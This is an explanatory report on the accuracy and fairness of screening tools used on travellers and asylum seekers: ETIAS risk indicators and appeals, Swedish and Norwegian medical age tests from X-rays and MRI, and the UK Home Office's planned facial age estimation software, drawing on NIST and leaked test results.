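The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises the Screening Board, which is itself only an advisory body. Frontex lists five members: its own Fundamental Rights Officer and representatives of its Consultative Forum on Fundamental Rights, the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Guidance Board regularly carries out appraisals and issues recommendations, and the Screening Board may ask for its opinion on particular indicators. The mandate Frontex describes does not include a power to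 block an indicator.

The Guidance Board has nevertheless begun to discuss the right questions. In 2023, FRA presented the board's members with a project on the risk of discrimination in the screening algorithm. According to FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, the members met in Warsaw in June 2025 and discussed how to assess indicators before use. FRA reports that they returned to the subject in April 2026 and also discussed evaluation after use. Neither announcement gives any results.

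The software's assessments of epidemic risk will be especially hard to evaluate after launch, because nobody will learn whether a refused applicant like Grace would have brought the infection to Spain. As with chest X-rays, officials could count the errors only by testing travellers for the disease, including some the software did not flag.

### What a refused applicant is told

If the National Unit refuses Grace, it must tell her the reason, in her case that she poses a high epidemic risk. It must also tell her that she can appeal and how she can see, correct or erase her data. The appeal follows the law of the country whose unit made the decision, so she may need a lawyer in a country where she has never lived.

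Grace can do more with this if the reasons are specific. The standard refusal form, in the rules reproduced by Lexaris, has a field for the "relevant facts and additional reasoning underlying the decision". If an official writes only "high epidemic risk", she cannot tell whether the problem was her city, her job or her nationality. If the official names the outbreak and the city, she can send a vaccination certificate or show that she moved away before the outbreak began.

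The Guidance Board has tried to improve this part of the procedure with a guidance note on applicants' right to an effective judicial remedy, which the EDPS announced in November 2025. Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, reports that the note covers clear reasons, access to files and openness about decisions that rely on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. National authorities were studying the note at the end of 2025. It is advisory, so applicants will benefit only if each country's unit follows it.

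The right to correct data is of little use to Grace, because her address is accurate and she disputes the inference officials drew from it. Tassinari notes that the regulation ties the right of correction to the National Unit's assessment and decision, not to the screening rules, which the Commission reviews separately. Karaiskou and Vavoula also find important shortcomings in the remedies ETIAS offers. Grace might win her appeal only after her holiday dates have passed, and the indicator could still flag the next healthy applicant from her city.

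## How accurate are age tests based on bones and teeth?

Doctors and dentists can estimate a young person's age from X-rays and scans, but the images show how far the bones and teeth have developed, which can differ by years between people of the same age. The tests can therefore tell a 14-year-old from a 25-year-old fairly well, but they often fail to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, who are on opposite sides of the legal line between child and adult. Officials use the tests mainly to find adults who claim to be children, so a false positive is a child classed as an adult, and a false negative is an adult classed as a child.

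Most of Europe uses these tests anyway. *Minor or adult?* (Richter, Kvaal and colleagues, 2026) compared the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, and found that only Ireland approves no medical method. The countries often distrust each other's results. Nine accept an age assessment from another country in the group, while sixteen do their own.

### What the images show

Bones lengthen at growth plates, strips of cartilage near their ends that gradually turn to bone. Examiners check how far this has gone in the hand, knee or collarbone. For the hand, they usually find the closest match in the Greulich and Pyle atlas, a book of reference X-rays from 1959. Wisdom teeth form late, and dentists grade their crowns and roots, often on Demirjian's scale from A to H, where H means the tooth is fully formed.

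The age ranges below come from *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age of unaccompanied asylum-seeking children*, a report by the UK government's scientific advisers. The country counts come from Richter and colleagues.

| Body part | Usual image | Ages at which it is informative | Countries using it, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and wrist | X-ray | Up to about 16 in girls, 18 in boys | 23 |
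| Knee | Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses no radiation | Up to about 16 in girls, 18 in boys | 2 |
| Wisdom teeth | X-ray | Up to about 18 | 21 |
| Collarbone | X-ray or CT scan | About 15 to 25 | 14 |

Once a growth plate has closed, it stays closed, so a mature hand looks much the same at 17, 25 and 50. According to *Estimating the 18-Year Threshold with Third Molars Radiographs*, the hand and wrist finish developing at 16.5 years on average. If Yonas's X-ray shows a fully mature hand at 17, that is common for his age. A mature collarbone is better evidence of adulthood because it develops last. But *BioAlder* (2023), Oslo universitetssykehus' manual for Norway's age tool, notes that a CT scan of the collarbone gives a higher dose of radiation than an ordinary X-ray, and does so close to glands and organs.

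The hand atlas is also weak because its makers designed it to show whether a child of known age was developing normally, while officials use it to infer an unknown age. In *The Reliability of the Greulich and Pyle Atlas*, Hackman and Black (2012) tested it on 406 hand X-rays from Scotland and found that it consistently overestimated the age of boys between 13 and 17. Richter and colleagues note that bones often develop late in people from poorer backgrounds, which makes them look younger than they are. Obesity and some medicines can speed up bone development.

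Many reference studies also suffer from a bias called age mimicry. If a study recruits nobody over 21, the average age of its participants with a mature tooth must be below 21. A study that recruits people up to 30 will report a higher average for the same tooth. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI) reviewed wisdom-tooth studies and had no confidence in the results of most of them. It could not conclude whether wisdom teeth develop differently in different parts of the world.

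### Sweden's knee-or-tooth rule

More than 240,000 people applied for asylum in Sweden in 2014 and 2015, over 40,000 of them as unaccompanied minors (Mostad and Tamsen, 2018, *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment procedures*). The government asked RMV, the national forensic medicine agency, to set up a central system of medical age assessment. There was a reasonable case for one. *Ethical aspects of medical age assessment in the asylum process* argues that officials who judge age only by appearance and behaviour will reach very different answers, and that racial or other prejudice may influence them.

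RMV used an MRI scan of the knee and an X-ray of the lower wisdom teeth. Two radiologists read the knee scan, and the knee counted as mature only if both judged it mature. Two dentists did the same for the teeth. If either the knee or the teeth were mature, RMV assessed a male as 18 or older. He therefore got the benefit of the doubt when two readers disagreed about the same body part, but not when only one of the two body parts was judged mature.

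In 2017, RMV tested 9,280 males with this procedure, and its rule classed 7,810 of them as adults. RMV had not published a validation study testing the whole procedure on volunteers of known age, so Mostad, a statistician, and Tamsen, a forensic doctor, worked backwards from the 2017 results. They modelled the chance that a male of any given age has a mature knee or tooth. They then used simulation to find which combinations of the ages at which knees and teeth mature and the mix of ages among those tested could have produced RMV's counts.

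They estimated that about 15% of the males were under 18, and that the rule classed 33% of these boys as adults and about 7% of the adults as children. The 33% figure is very uncertain, with the model's 95% interval running from 6% to 61%.

The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Half of males have a mature knee at about 18.5 and mature wisdom teeth at about 19.5. Both starting values came from published studies, with wide margins.
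- About 35% of those tested were under 18. This was also only a starting value, which the results then pulled down.
- Among males of the same age, one whose teeth mature early is no more likely than the others to have an early knee.
- The asylum seekers matured at the same ages as the people in the reference studies.

The studies behind the first assumption disagree widely, so the 33% is a rough central estimate. In one study, every man aged 20 to 25 had fully formed wisdom teeth, while in another, 9.4% of men aged 25 did not. A firmer result is that knees, as RMV read them, matured 1 to 1.5 years before teeth. This held under every set of starting values that Mostad and Tamsen tried. Among the males, 1,735 had a mature knee with immature teeth and only 348 had mature teeth with an immature knee, although RMV had said that knees generally mature later.

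The order matters because, under an either-or rule, the body part that matures first usually determines the result. If both images are readable, the model's average values give the following chances for two individuals.

| | Boy aged 17½ | Man aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature knee | 34% | 90% |
| Mature teeth | 12% | 65% |
| At least one mature (the Swedish rule for males) | 42% | 96% |
| Both mature | 4% | 58% |

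If RMV had required both, the boy's risk of being wrongly judged an adult would have fallen from 42% to 4%, but the test would have failed to identify 42% of 20-year-old men as adults. RMV adopted the stricter rule for women in 2018, after a study found that most girls of 16 and 17 already had mature knees.

Civil Rights Defenders' *Sammanställning av kritiken mot medicinska åldersbedömningar år 2017 och framåt* (2019), a timeline of the criticism, records that two other statisticians, Johan Bring and Lars Rönnegård, examined a government study of knee scans and estimated a 21% risk that a 17-year-old would be classified as 18. German scientists who had developed a similar method also re-examined scans of 137 knees that RMV had called mature, and judged 75 of them immature. These cases came from private requests for a second opinion, so they cannot give an error rate for all the knees, but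 they suggest a problem with RMV's assessments.

### RMV's reply, and Sweden's method now

RMV responded by checking the reliability of its readings, meaning whether its readers were consistent. This does not establish whether a mature knee means that someone is 18. On 30 October 2018, after extensive criticism, RMV also published a clarification about its age assessments in asylum cases.

RMV's documents offer two defences. *Kvalitetsgranskning avseende stadieindelning med magnetkamera*, a quality review of the knee readings, says that if one radiologist sees an open growth plate and another sees a closed one, the open reading prevails. This protects a boy from one careless reading, but not from being classified as an adult because his knee matured early. The second defence is that a medical opinion is only one piece of evidence for the Migration Agency, which makes the decision. *Exempel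 på rättsmedicinskt utlåtande om ålder*, a specimen opinion, states that RMV's methods cannot reach the top level of certainty, at which no doubt remains that a person is over 18. That is a fair description of the evidence, though Mostad and Tamsen observed that in practice the procedure had worked as a classification rule.

Sweden has since changed its method. As Richter and colleagues describe it, RMV now combines the wisdom teeth with a knee scan, a hand X-ray or a collarbone scan, depending on whether the age limit in question is 15, 18 or 21. Two dentists grade the teeth independently, and the lower grade counts if they differ. A statistical model then produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how common that combination of tooth and bone stages is among people over and under the age limit. RMV's statement always includes a margin of error. Testing is voluntary and requires written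 consent.

### Norway's BioAlder

BioAlder, a statistical tool from Oslo University Hospital, converts the developmental stage of a hand or a tooth into a distribution of likely ages. It does not classify anyone as a child or an adult. The hospital built the March 2023 version on data about 22,941 young people of known age from 22 countries; 8,133 contributed hand data and 14,808 contributed tooth data. Botswana is the only African country included, and according to the tool's own manual, the data poorly represent many of the populations from which young asylum seekers come.

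The model first estimates how likely each stage is at each age. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each age is given a boy's stage, assuming that before the test he was equally likely to be any age from 7 to 20.5. If there is a hand stage as well as a tooth stage, it multiplies the two results, which assumes that errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other.

The report gives 75% and 95% prediction intervals, the age ranges that should contain 75% and 95% of people with the same result if the reference data and the assumed mix of ages fit those people. For example, if the 75% interval starts at exactly 18, one in eight people with that result should be under 18.

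The assumed mix has a large effect on mature results, because a mature tooth is equally compatible with 21 and 50. The hospital's own figures for a boy with a fully formed wisdom tooth show how much depends on the oldest age that the model allows:

| Oldest age allowed | 19 | 20 | 20.5 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is under 18 | 31% | 13% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

Every column refers to the same tooth. The hospital first considered a limit of 23 for boys, but checks against Swiss and Botswanan data showed a high risk of treating children as adults, so it settled on 20.5, a judgement that favours the child.

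BioAlder remains in use with less evidence than its designers intended. *Age assessment of unaccompanied minor asylum seekers*, a guide for applicants from the Norwegian immigration directorate (UDI), recommends X-rays of both a wisdom tooth and the hand but says that current practice is to X-ray only one wisdom tooth. Olram wrote on the directorate's behalf in *Misvisende kritikk av biologiske aldersundersøkelser* that criticism had made it nearly impossible to find radiologists to read the hand X-rays.

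Leaving out the hand X-ray can make a large difference to an individual boy's result. In the model, a boy with a mature tooth has a 9% chance of being under 18 when only the tooth is examined. Adding the hand X-ray lowers that chance to 3% if his hand is fully mature and raises it to 30% if his hand is one stage short of maturity.

Consent is another problem. The BioAlder manual states that the conditions for free and informed consent do not exist, so staff do not ask for it. Applicants may refuse the test, but the directorate warns that refusing may affect their application. Aarseth and Tønsaker argue in *While we await a new method of determining the age* that doctors should use only accurate methods for a decision this important, and that no accurate method exists yet.

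### The same result in two groups

As with tuberculosis, what a positive result means depends on who else takes the test. Suppose that the Swedish rule classes 33% of children and 93% of adults as adults, as Mostad and Tamsen estimated. If *c* is the share of children among those tested, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person with an "adult" result is really a child:

0.33 × *c* ÷ (0.33 × *c* + 0.93 × (1 − *c*))

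The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people.

| | 800 children, 200 adults | 200 children, 800 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Children classed as adults (false positives) | 264 | 66 |
| Adults classed as adults | 186 | 744 |
| Share of "adult" results that are wrong | 264 of 450 (59%) | 66 of 810 (8%) |

With the same test, an "adult" result is wrong more often than right in the first group but right more than nine times in ten in the second. In real groups, the 33% would also be higher if most of the children were 17 and lower if most were 15.

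Norwegian experts argued over this point in 2022. In *Erroneous age assessment of young asylum seekers*, Aarseth, Sund and colleagues imagined 100 applicants who all claim to be 17, of whom ten are really 18. If BioAlder flags nine of the ten as adults but also flags five of the 17-year-olds, only 64% of those flagged are adults. The researchers accused the directorate of treating the same result as an 87.5% probability that the applicant is an adult. Under the directorate's rules, an applicant who cannot show that he is probably a minor is normally assigned an age of 18, so such a mistake could decide the case.

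BioAlder's developers, whose department the directorate funds, replied in *Vi tar usikkerheten rundt biologisk aldersvurdering på alvor* (Bachs, Bleka and colleagues). They reached nearly the same figure, finding that 65% of "adult" results would be right in a group in which 90% are children. But they thought such a group rather extreme, since the directorate usually tests people it already suspects of being over 18. If 70% of the group were children, 88% of the "adult" results would be right, rising to 94% if half were children.

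The two sides therefore agreed on the arithmetic but differed about what share of the people tested are adults, which nobody knows. If caseworkers are good at spotting adults, most "adult" results will be correct, but if they send many children for testing, the test will confirm their mistakes more often. Sweden now reports a likelihood ratio, which keeps the physical evidence separate from the guess about the share of adults, though the official still has to combine the two.

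The developers also reported a check on 254 people under 18 from Lebanon. Up to 6% were younger than the lower limit of their 95% interval, compared with an expected 2.5%. Another study of young Lebanese, *Accuracy of third molar eruption for legal age estimation*, used the emergence of wisdom teeth and wrongly placed only two minors in the final, "adult" phase. But it may have missed many adults, as cautious thresholds usually do.

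### Software that reads hand X-rays

Hospitals can also have software read hand X-rays. BoneXpert, from the Danish company Visiana, makes eight to thirteen separate estimates of bone age from one image, using the Greulich and Pyle atlas, according to *Player ranking is associated with physical performance and body composition*, a study of young footballers. The software removes disagreement between readers, which helps doctors who track a child's growth.

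In clinical use, BoneXpert's bone ages agree closely with those of radiologists. *A Piece of the Puzzle*, a study of 337 patients, found a correlation of 0.97 between the software's readings and a radiologist's. But the patients' average bone age was 12.75, while their average true age was 13.58. That gap is useful to a doctor treating a growth problem, whereas an immigration official who took bone age as true age would underestimate these patients' ages by ten months on average, even if the software matched the radiologist perfectly.

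Richter and colleagues report that Finland uses BoneXpert in asylum cases. Two forensic dentists always carry out the assessment, and they rely mainly on the teeth. Differences between populations matter more in asylum cases than in a clinic. The BioAlder manual cites a 2010 study by Thodberg and Sävendahl, which used BoneXpert in four ethnic groups, as evidence that average bone age can differ by up to a year between parts of the world. It is unclear whether genes, diet or living conditions explain this. A one-year difference is enough to make a typical 17-year-old appear to be 18 on the test. Because the study dates from 2010, it is weak evidence of how the current version of BoneXpert performs on young people now seeking asylum in Finland.

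### Why the UK dropped X-rays and scans

The UK's scientific advisers had proposed choosing which body parts to examine based on the person's sex and claimed age, and using the results only to check whether the claimed age was possible. A mature wisdom tooth would then be no reason to reject a claimed age of 17, because many 17-year-olds have one.

The Home Office has since turned to facial age estimation, and its guide of May 2026 confirms that it is no longer pursuing X-rays and scans. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective option (UK Parliament, *Age assessment checks*, 2025). The minister said it could give workable results much sooner than bone X-rays or MRI, at a fraction of the cost, and without a medical procedure or supervision. These are sensible reasons for avoiding needless X-rays of children, but the minister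 did not compare how often each method mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult.

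## How accurate is facial age estimation around the age of 18?

Facial age estimates for young people are usually off by two or three years, so, like X-rays of bones and teeth, they are unreliable for people close to 18. They are also less accurate for poor photographs and for many African faces, and British border officers will have to deal with both. Here, a false positive is a child the software classes as an adult, and a false negative is an adult it classes as a child.

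### How software learns age from a face

Developers train facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages they know. The model estimates the age of the person in each photograph, and its first estimates are little better than random guesses. A formula called a loss function measures the error, and the training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce it. Over a very large number of photographs, the model learns which patterns go with each age. The developers then test it on faces they kept out of the training.

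The model learns how people of a given age typically look, so a 17-year-old who looks older than most will get a high estimate even when the software works as intended. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the Home Office's former committee of age-assessment scientists, makes this point in The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026). He calls the software "hideously inaccurate" and argues that it interprets changes in appearance that are "fundamentally biological".

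Training also reduces the total error over all the photographs, so large errors on a small group barely affect the result. If few of the faces come from Eritrea or Sudan, a model can score well overall and still do badly on Eritreans and Sudanese. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a 2026 study by the UK's science and technology ministry, which found that a shortage of high-quality, representative data was the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness. A simple loss function also penalizes an estimate two years too high the same as one two years too low, although at the border only an overestimate can put a child in adult housing.

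Developers can instead train software to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is over 18, but this doesn't seem to help. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found that the yes-or-no kind did no better than the kind that estimates an age.

### The British plan

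The Home Office is still testing facial age estimation and has not used it in live asylum decisions. In July 2025 a minister told the UK Parliament that it could be fully part of the age assessment system during 2026. In its tender notice, the Home Office (2025) valued the contract at £1.3 million and gave a start date in January 2026, which passed without a contract. Hanson (2026) explained in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer, that testing and evaluation had taken longer than expected.

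In May 2026 the department awarded a three-year contract worth £322,000 to Akhter Computers, a British IT company. Cognitec Systems, a face recognition company from Dresden, supplies the algorithm as a subcontractor, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. In June, Norris (2026) stated in *Age Assurance*, another ministerial answer, that the software was not yet in use and that the government expected to introduce it in 2027. The Biometric Update article wrongly describes the award as a move into operational use.

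The Home Office expects to try the software on live cases at Western Jet Foil, the processing centre in Dover, and to roll it out in mid-2027, according to a BBC report relayed by EIN, a British immigration law information service. There is no public sign that the plan has changed this autumn. On 2 November, *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) gave the same years for testing and border use, and Foxglove's campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood*, updated in late October, still described the plan as going ahead.

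A minister told the UK Parliament that the Home Office has not yet decided how officers will see the estimate or how much weight it will carry. The Home Office also has not announced a threshold. No one can therefore give an error rate for the British system as a whole, only for the algorithms it might use.

### What the Home Office found in its own tests

Home Office biometrics staff tested seven commercial algorithms and wrote up the results in April 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* drew on a leaked copy of that write-up. Most of the 2.5 million test images came from visa and residence permit records. A smaller subset showed asylum seekers, and about 500 people in the data had been photographed at their first encounter with officials, which is when officers usually question someone's age.

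Most of the published results concern the "best performing supplier", which is unnamed in the leaked document and may or may not be Cognitec. The Home Office has confirmed that Cognitec was one of the seven, according to The Independent, but it also said that the conclusions did not relate to its purchase of software from any provider. These results are best read as a guide to what a leading algorithm could do in early 2025.

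On average, this algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. The Independent also reports that one in 20 estimates for a person aged 17½ fell outside the range from 14 to 22½. That range extends 3½ years below the true age and five years above it, so the errors tend towards overestimating age. If the estimates follow a bell curve, with as many above the range as below it, the average estimate is 18¼. About 55% of people aged 17½ would then be classed as adults at a threshold of 18, and about 21% at a threshold of 20.

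The algorithm was less accurate for females than for males, and much less accurate for people from Sub-Saharan Africa. The average error for Sub-Saharan males was double that for other groups. For Sub-Saharan girls under 18, the average error was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of a 14-year-old girl, whom the software could take for an adult because an error of that size would put her age at 18.6.

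The mean absolute error of 4.6 years ignores direction, so the software may have judged some of the girls to be younger than they were. But the algorithm tended to overestimate the ages of minors in general, which suggests that many of the errors were overestimates. Some errors must also have been larger than 4.6 years, because that figure is an average.

The weakness affects the people the software is most likely to assess. The Independent reported that 2,331 of the asylum seekers whose age was questioned in 2025 were from Sub-Saharan Africa, 36% of the total and more than from any other region. Lighthouse Reports found in Home Office statistics that Europeans made up less than 2%.

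### What NIST's data show about Cognitec

Better evidence about Cognitec itself comes from NIST, which tests algorithms that developers choose to submit. It runs them on about 11 million photographs from US visa offices, immigration offices, border crossings and police stations. Cognitec submitted a new version on 30 April 2026, and Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind the charts on its online report card. The journalists focused on two of the four sets of photographs, which NIST (2026) describes as follows.

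| | Application photographs | Border photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Place | US immigration offices | US border crossings |
| Conditions | Plain background, glasses removed | Webcam, head often at an angle, poor light on the face |
| Size in pixels | 300 × 300 | 240 × 300 |
| 16-year-olds classed as 18 or over | More than a third | More than two-thirds |

Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked Home Office evaluation, but it comes from the journalists' own analysis of NIST's data. The figure concerns a version of Cognitec's software that did not exist when the Home Office wrote its report. The Independent calls the better photographs visa photographs, but NIST's visa photographs are a separate set, taken at consular offices in Mexico.

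The results differed greatly by place of birth. Across all the sets of photographs, the software classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults and fewer than a quarter of Eastern European ones. The difference between the sexes was less consistent, with the software misclassifying boys more often than girls on the border photographs but less often on the application photographs.

NIST's regions do not match the nationalities of people arriving in Britain very well. Its West African group covers eight countries, including Nigeria, Ghana and Mali, and its East African group covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. Eritrea is in neither group, although Eritreans and Sudanese are now the largest nationalities on small boats. Afghans count as South Asian, and none of the six regions includes Iran.

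The report card's curves show the error rate at every possible threshold, but only for ages 16 and 25. The error rate at 17 is almost certainly higher than at 16, because a smaller overestimate would put a 17-year-old's estimated age past 18. Lighthouse Reports notes that the software estimated few 25-year-olds to be under 18.

### From error rates to estimated ages

NIST plots the share of 16-year-olds whom the software classes as adults at every possible threshold. This false-positive curve contains more information than it seems to, because a 16-year-old counts as a false positive at a threshold of 20 only if the software estimated his age at 20 or more. Each point on the curve is therefore the share of estimates at or above that age. Subtracting one point from another gives the share of estimates in between:

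share estimated from *a* up to *b* = (share at *a* or over) − (share at *b* or over)

The table applies this to an imaginary program. The middle column gives the values from the curve, and the last column gives the result of the subtraction.

| Age | Share of 16-year-olds estimated at this age or over | Share estimated from this age up to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 98% | 16% |
| 16 | 82% | 22% |
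| 18 | 60% | 30% |
| 20 | 30% | 21% |
| 22 | 9% | 7% |
| 24 | 2% | 2% (24 or over) |

The remaining 2% got an estimate below 14. The curve falls below 50% between 18 and 20, so the median estimate is in that range, two to four years above the true age.

On border photographs, Cognitec's software estimated that more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds were 18 or over, so it overestimated most of their ages by at least two years. Random scatter around the right age would have put about as many estimates below 16 as above it, so the errors were at least partly systematic.

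Mean absolute error does not show how often a program mistakes children for adults. If one program always estimates two and a half years too high and another always two and a half years too low, they have the same mean absolute error, but the first classes every 16-year-old as an adult and the second classes none of them as adults. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore warn that the measure is unsuitable for judging whether software can check an age limit.

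### What a higher challenge age costs

Officials could allow for errors by setting a challenge age above 18. If the software estimates that Yonas, who is 17, is 19.4, officials would treat him as an adult with a challenge age of 18 but as a child with a challenge age of 20. The Home Office points out that companies checking whether customers are over 18 often set the challenge age at 25.

A high challenge age causes little trouble in a shop. If the software estimates that a 22-year-old customer is 21, he can show a driving licence and buy the wine. An asylum seeker without papers can't prove his age, so if officers follow the software's result, he goes into the children's system until a local authority looks at his case. That protects Yonas, but it also places many adults with children.

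Hanaoka and colleagues' results for an earlier version of Cognitec's software, which the company submitted in 2025, give an idea of how many. The researchers used application photographs and gave equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth.

| True age | Classed as adults, challenge age 25 | Classed as adults, challenge age 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
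| 17 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 19 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.2% |

With a threshold of 25, the software classes few children as adults, but it also identifies only one in eight 20-year-olds as an adult. In a group of 500 people aged 17 and 500 aged 20, it would class about 14 of the children and 62 of the adults as adults, so 18% of its "adult" results would be wrong. It would class the other 438 or so adults as children. With a threshold of 28, it would misclassify only three children, but it would recognise just 16 of the 500 adults.

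According to The Independent, the Home Office's testers similarly wrote that a threshold of 25 would lead to a "large" number of adults being treated as minors. A threshold of 20 or 21 would correctly identify more adults but misclassify more children as adults. The right threshold depends on which mistake policymakers consider worse and on how many people of each age officers decide to scan.

The case for a high threshold is reasonable. The Home Office argues that a challenge age could reflect the margin that officers already allow when they look for people "significantly over 18". With such a threshold, the software would mostly identify people well into their twenties who claim to be 17. It would do little to help with the hardest cases, because most people between 18 and 20 would fall below the threshold along with the children.

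### Why the gap between groups widens

Raising the challenge age reduces the number of misclassified children in every group, but it can spread the remaining errors less evenly. Lighthouse Reports found that, at a threshold of 18, West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be misclassified as adults by Cognitec's software. At 24, they were more than ten times as likely.

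Both things can happen at once because the estimates for the two groups centre on different ages. Suppose that estimates for Eastern European 16-year-olds form a bell curve around 16, and those for West African 16-year-olds form one around 18.3, both with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.7 years. Testing 10,000 children from each group would then give these results. The numbers are invented, but they roughly reproduce the ratios that Lighthouse Reports found.

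| Challenge age | West African children classed as adults | Eastern European children classed as adults | Both groups together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5,442 | 2,294 | 7,736 | 2.4 |
| 21 | 1,587 | 320 | 1,907 | 5 |
| 24 | 174 | 15 | 189 | 11 |

Total errors fall by 98% between the first row and the last, while the ratio more than quadruples. At a threshold of 24, the software misclassifies an Eastern European child only if the estimate is at least eight years above that group's average, compared with 5.7 years for a West African child. On a bell curve, values quickly become rarer further from the average, so gaps of eight years are far less common than gaps of 5.7.

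The ratio alone is therefore a poor reason to keep the threshold low. In this example, raising the threshold from 18 to 24 prevents the misclassification of 5,268 West African children and 2,279 Eastern European children, so the group with the worse results benefits more. But nearly all the children whom the software still misclassifies are West African, which an official who looked only at the low overall error rate would miss.

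NIST's test data also show that an algorithm with more equal error rates across regions can be worse for boys from every region. Hanaoka and colleagues summarise the inequality between regions with a Gini coefficient, which is zero when every region has the same error rate. For 17-year-old boys at a challenge age of 25, the earlier Cognitec version scored 0.53 and a rival algorithm, hzailu-001, scored 0.15. But hzailu-001 misclassified between 34% and 68% of boys in each of the six regions, whereas Cognitec's highest rate was 4%, for West Africans.

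Ratios at high thresholds are also unstable because they depend on very few errors. Among girls aged 17, the same Cognitec version misclassified about 8% of East Africans and 0.6% of Eastern Europeans, a ratio of roughly 13. But the margins of error were 3 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. One or two more errors among the Eastern European girls could have changed the ratio a great deal, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size.

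### The replies, and the better figures

The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" and "does not replace or overrule human judgement". It added that officials will always treat people whose age is uncertain as children until they have been assessed further. This protects a child only if the officer is uncertain, and an estimate of 22 for a 17-year-old could remove that uncertainty. Whether officers will overrule a wrong estimate is a separate question from how accurate the software is. The Home Office has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review its tests and trials independently.

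Cognitec said it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. On bias, it said that differences between groups affect every algorithm in NIST's tests and that the reasons are "extremely complex and often related to image quality issues". The company is trying to reduce these differences with new test methods, different loss functions and more diverse training data. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, it also said that different test images give different results.

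Image quality matters, but it cannot fully explain the gaps between regions, because they also appear in the application photographs, which officials took with proper lighting and a plain background.

Cognitec also said that its bias is low compared with other algorithms of similar accuracy. NIST's results for the earlier version only partly support this. Among 17-year-old boys at a challenge age of 25, its Gini coefficient was 0.53. Its closest competitors had higher coefficients: 0.58 and 0.75 for two versions from Idemia, and 0.66 for one from Regula. But when Hanaoka and colleagues compared both sexes across three regions, Cognitec's coefficient was 0.74, higher than the Idemia versions' 0.59 and 0.65. The high error rate for East African girls accounts for much of the difference.

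The company has a stronger case on overall accuracy. Cognitec (2025) announced in August that it had the best average ranking in NIST's test across both sexes and all six regions. Hanaoka and colleagues' figures show that only three of the other 32 algorithms misclassified fewer 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that the newest version has improved further for East African females. The Home Office has probably bought one of the better products available, so the high error rates at a threshold of 18 are more likely to reflect the limits of the technology than a bad choice of supplier.

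Some vendors advertise much smaller errors. Yoti, a British company whose software checks ages online, reports a mean absolute error of 1.3 years for people aged 13 to 17, according to POST. The Home Office puts the error of the best systems at about 2.5 years between 16 and 18. Both figures can be right because they come from different photographs of different people. An error of 1.3 years would be a real improvement, but according to a government study cited by POST, even an average error of one to two years could lead software to mistake a 16-year-old for an 18-year-old.

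The best results also tend to come from the easiest cases. Biometric Update quotes an error of 1.71 years for a recent Yoti algorithm in NIST's tests, but that figure is for white men aged 18 to 30 in photographs with 120 to 199 pixels between the eyes. NIST's border photographs average 38 pixels between the eyes. For people aged 18 to 24, an earlier Yoti version had a mean absolute error of 2.4 years on police photographs and 4.3 years on border photographs. Cognitec's earlier version differed less between the two, with errors of 2.4 and 3.1 years.

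Accuracy is still improving. The lowest error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024, and the newest algorithms show smaller gaps in accuracy between groups. With a better model, the Home Office could lower the challenge age without misclassifying more children as adults. But 17- and 18-year-olds often look the same age, so more training photographs will not eliminate errors.

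### Faces after a Channel crossing

NIST's border photographs are probably the closest public match for pictures taken at Dover, but age estimates may still be more accurate on them than they would be at Dover. They show travellers who cooperated with an officer at a US border crossing. Many people who arrive in Britain by small boat have spent months on a dangerous journey, and officers may photograph them soon after they come ashore.

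According to WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, Home Office testers noted that "temporary aging" from trauma and the stress of travel appeared to affect the estimates. They also found that photographs from the first encounter were "routinely worse" than later photographs of the same people. Because temporary aging and poor photographs occurred together, the testers could not tell which distorted the results more, and they could not study the effect of stress systematically.

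The Home Office could buy better cameras and lights and reject blurred images if the problem is poor photographs. Better equipment wouldn't help if the problem is exhaustion in people's faces, and officers would have to wait until people had eaten and slept before photographing them. Waiting is awkward because the initial age decision is meant to settle where someone goes next. WIRED and its partners asked whether there would be rules on when and where officers take the photographs, but the Home Office did not answer directly.

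A trial on live cases could supply some of the missing evidence, but accuracy will be harder to measure than in NIST's tests, because NIST knows the ages of the people in its photographs and officers will use the software mainly on people who cannot prove theirs. The Home Office could compare the estimates with later assessments by local authorities, although social workers also make mistakes and might be influenced if they knew the software's result. It could also check the estimates against passports and birth certificates that turn up later. That would give more reliable evidence, but only about people who manage to obtain documents, and they may differ from those who never do.

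## Will border officers catch the software's mistakes?

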